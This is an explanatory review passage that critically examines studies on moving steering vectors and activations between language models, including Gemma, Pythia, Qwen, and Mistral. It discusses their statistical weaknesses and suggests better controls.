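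In a second test, Bello and colleagues gave the 9B model multiple-choice questions on a range of behaviours and measured how strongly it preferred one option over the other on each question, once with its own vector and once with the vector from the 2B model. At each steering strength, the two sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so the preferences would correlate even if one vector did nothing. Suppose the unsteered preferences on three questions are −4, 0 and 5, and the model's own vector adds 1 to each. A transferred vector with no effect leaves them unchanged, and the correlation is still 1. Correlating the changes from the unsteered preferences would be a better test. Bello and colleagues also report low squared errors, but these can be low when both vectors have small effects.

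In a third experiment, they took sparse autoencoder latents for capital letters, dogs and French from the 2B model and used them to steer the 9B model. One version mapped the 2B model's vectors as before. Another fitted a map directly from the latents' activation strengths to the 9B model's activations, and this worked better. Their theory predicts this, because the direct map avoids a lossy step. The direct version could also have worked better because it produces something much like the 9B model's own vector. The 2B model supplies only how strongly each text activates a latent, such as the one for dogs, and the regression finds the matching direction in the 9B model's own activations.

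As further support, Bello and colleagues predicted the 2B autoencoder's 16,384 vectors from the 9B autoencoder's and got a total error of about 114. They call this low because random matrices gave much larger errors. But they paired the latents by their position in each dictionary, which is arbitrary in separately trained autoencoders. A regression with 3,584 predictors explains about 22% of the variation in 16,384 unrelated rows. If each vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the expected error for unrelated rows is

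$$\sqrt{16{,}384}\times\sqrt{0.78}\approx 113.$$

The reported error is therefore at chance level. The random matrices probably had larger errors only because their entries were larger. This doesn't count against the steering results, which used a map fitted on properly paired activations.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that steering vectors moved through an affine map can effectively recover the performance of the originals, although their results with Gemma varied widely across languages.

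### Copies that differ only in their random seed

McCann tested whether a steering vector works without a map between models that have the same design and training data but different random seeds. The tests used a two-layer transformer of width 64 and Pythia-70m. The two-layer model read sequences of brackets and had to report how deeply they were nested and whether the sequence was still valid. McCann gave four other copies of this model the first copy's trained input and output weights, froze those weights, and trained the layers in between from new random seeds. McCann then made three steering vectors in the first copy and added them unchanged to the other four.

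- **Nesting depth.** The vector transferred cleanly. At one strength, its effect in the other copies was 1.02 times its effect in the first.
- **Invalid sequences.** The vector transferred weakly. The other copies needed about four times the strength for the same effect.
- **Closing brackets.** At a low strength, the vector had no effect in the first copy but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others. At twice that strength, its effect was 8.4 times as large in the others. McCann calls this regime inverted.

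The depth direction transfers cleanly because every copy reads depth from the residual stream with the same frozen output weights, so the direction those weights read has to be the same in all of them. This transfer follows from the design of the experiment and isn't evidence that separate training runs converge on the same direction. The closing-bracket direction matters mainly inside the layers that trained separately, so it doesn't have to be the same in every copy.

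The copies of Pythia-70m shared no weights, and all three vectors tested on them fell into the inverted regime. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. Each vector was computed from 20 sentences per class, and the three represented positive versus negative sentiment, the choice between names, and the size of numbers.

"Inverted" is a misleading name for this result. McCann describes it in one place as a reversed sign, but the measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, which shows how much the predictions changed but not in which direction. There is no evidence that a positive-sentiment vector made the other copies more negative.

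A simpler explanation is that a vector from one copy is an unrelated direction in another, as expected if their coordinates differ by a random rotation. Activations vary little in most directions, so a large step in an unrelated direction may produce activations the later layers never normally receive. Steering with a random vector of equal length would test this explanation, because it should disturb the model about as much. McCann recommends rotating vectors before transferring them, which makes sense because rotation worked well for autoencoders in the same study. But the steering experiments showed only that transfer fails with unrotated vectors, and did not test rotated ones.

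Another 2026 study seems to conflict with this. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* describes inserting activations from a model trained on one language into a model trained on another, with no learned map. The activations shifted predictions in directions that fit their meaning, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This shouldn't happen if the models' coordinates are unrelated. The models may have started training from the same random weights and kept partly similar axes. Applying a random rotation to the activations before inserting them would show whether the effect depends on shared axes.

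### When similarity, retrieval and injection disagree

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first released in August 2026, compared three kinds of evidence for the same four models. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B generate text one token at a time. The fourth model, the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, reads a whole text at once.

Linear CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was much lower for the trained models (0.013 to 0.015) than for untrained versions with random weights (0.81 to 0.82). Mutual nearest neighbours gave the opposite order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained ones. The study attributes the low CKA to a few very large activation dimensions in the trained models. The untrained models may have scored high because the comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 words.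 White noise of the same widths would score about 0.94 on 48 inputs.

For retrieval, the study trained a small neural network to map one model's activations for a question to another's, then checked whether each mapped activation was closest to the right question among 20 new ones. For injection, it gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the last token's activation at a middle layer with the mapped activation for one of ten questions. The receiver then generated 25 tokens, and the trial counted as a success if its average activation for that text was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19. As a control, the study injected the mapped activation for a different question.

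| Sender and receiver | Correct retrievals | Successes, right question injected | Successes, wrong question injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 9 of 20 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 10 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 9 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 1 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |

A good result on one measure didn't reliably predict a good result on the next. Neighbour overlap between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was within or close to the range for the other pairs, yet retrieval was at chance. Retrieval was equally good for all three remaining pairs, but injection worked for only one. Mistral-7B was the receiver in both failures. It differed in size from Phi-3-mini and, unlike Phi-3-mini, wasn't trained to follow instructions. The injection may also have been at the wrong layer for Mistral, so the failures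 don't prove that it represents the questions differently.

The samples are very small. The retrieval rate of 9 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 65%. The successful injection result has a corrected p-value of 0.047, but its 30 trials came from ten questions with three random seeds each. If the seven successes came from only three questions, the fewest possible, a test that counts each question once would give p = 0.25.

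The design is still stronger in one respect than most steering studies, because the receiver never saw the question, so anything in its output related to the question had to come from the injected activation. The control used another question's activation. The topic or type of question seems to have carried over, but usually not enough to produce the right answer. After the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle, and after the activation for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals.

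### What a random vector can't rule out

Suppose a receiver of width 4,096 answers yes-or-no questions, and one direction in its activations controls how strongly it favours the correct answer. A random vector typically has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with that direction, so a transferred vector with a cosine of 0.3 would shift that preference about 19 times as much. This would be true even if the map produced the same vector for every question with that answer. Outperforming a random vector would therefore show that the transferred vector has an effect, but not that it contains anything about the particular question.

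One can write the transferred vector for input *i* as

$$d_i=g+e_i,$$

where *g* is the average over inputs with the same answer and $e_i$ is whatever is specific to this input. A random vector contains neither part, so beating it doesn't show which one did the work. Replacing $d_i$ with the vector $d_j$ from another input with the same answer keeps *g* and changes only the specific part.

Xie, Cao and colleagues made this replacement in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (November 2026). They used two groups of three models. The mixed group contained Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The Qwen group contained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and a 7B Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Within each group, every model served as both sender and receiver with each of the other two.

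Their main task used 64 short stories, each with one action that follows a stated norm and one that breaks it. The receiver read the norm, the situation and one of the actions, and had to classify the action with one of two symbols. The transfer worked as follows:

1. Run the sender on both versions of the story and subtract one activation from the other.
2. Map the difference into the receiver through a two-dimensional space shared by the group.
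3. Use the official answer to choose the vector's sign, and scale it to a fixed length for that receiver.
4. Add half of the result to the receiver's activation at the last token of the prompt.
5. Repeat with the vector from another story that has the same answer, and compare the log-odds the receiver gives to the correct symbol.

In one story, Chad has failed a math test and must decide whether to tell his parents the truth. The replacement vector came from a story in which Hank wipes his shoes before entering a friend's house. Both are cases of following a norm. With Llama as sender and Gemma as receiver, Chad's vector gave the correct symbol a score of 33.000 and the wrong one 26.625, a margin of 6.375. With Hank's vector, the scores were 36.750 and 35.750, a margin of 1.000. The receiver chose the correct symbol both times, but the margin fell by 5.375, which is the part of the effect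 that depends on using Chad's vector.

Across all stories in the mixed group, the log-odds of the correct answer were 1.913 higher with a story's own vector than with the replacement (95% interval 1.370 to 2.455), so the odds were about 6.8 times as high. In the Qwen group, the difference was −0.012 (−0.450 to 0.402). Yet a generic vector, the average over other stories with the same answer, raised the Qwen group's log-odds by 1.978 compared with no vector. The accuracies follow the same pattern.

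| Vector added | Accuracy, mixed group | Accuracy, Qwen group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| Generic | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| From the same story | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| From the most similar other story | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| From a shuffled other story | 87.5% | 88.2% |

In the Qwen group, any vector with the right answer improved results by about three points. A study that compared the story's own vector only with no vector would have reported a successful transfer, and a study that compared it with random vectors probably would have too. In the mixed group, only the story's own vector gave a large improvement.

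Even the mixed group's result doesn't prove that the vector carried the story's content. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a better geometric fit with the receiver or a better-calibrated push. The two-dimensional map makes this a serious possibility. For a given sender and receiver, all transferred vectors lie in one plane and are scaled to the same length, so vectors from different stories can differ only in angle. A single angle can't encode much about Chad, his parents or the test, although it could encode how clear-cut a case is.

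If story content mattered, vectors from similar stories should also be better substitutes than vectors from unrelated ones. But in the mixed group, the most similar story's vector did worse than a shuffled one. This is weak evidence, because the matching relied on shared words and even the best matches had little in common.

The results also changed with the task. In a second experiment, the models chose the better of two endings for 96 four-sentence stories. This time the story's own vector had a small advantage in the Qwen group, 0.226 in log-odds (0.082 to 0.370), while the mixed group's advantage of 0.123 was not clearly different from zero (−0.052 to 0.298). Accuracy didn't improve in either group, though it was already above 95% without a vector. The Qwen group's average also depended on a minority of stories, since the median advantage was only 0.042.

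Xie and colleagues then repeated this experiment with larger shared spaces, which can carry more detail about each story. The Qwen group's advantage was 0.203 with four dimensions, 0.165 with six and 0.132 with eight. If story details caused the advantage, one would expect it to grow with more dimensions. The estimates fell instead, although the intervals are too wide to be sure that the advantage shrank.

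In both experiments, the receiver had already read the story, and the researchers used the official answer to set the vector's sign. A more direct test of content would be to hide one fact from the receiver, such as whether Chad failed mathematics or history, and change only that fact in the sender's text. If the receiver named the right subject more often with the vector from the matching version than with the vector from the other version, the vector must have carried that fact.
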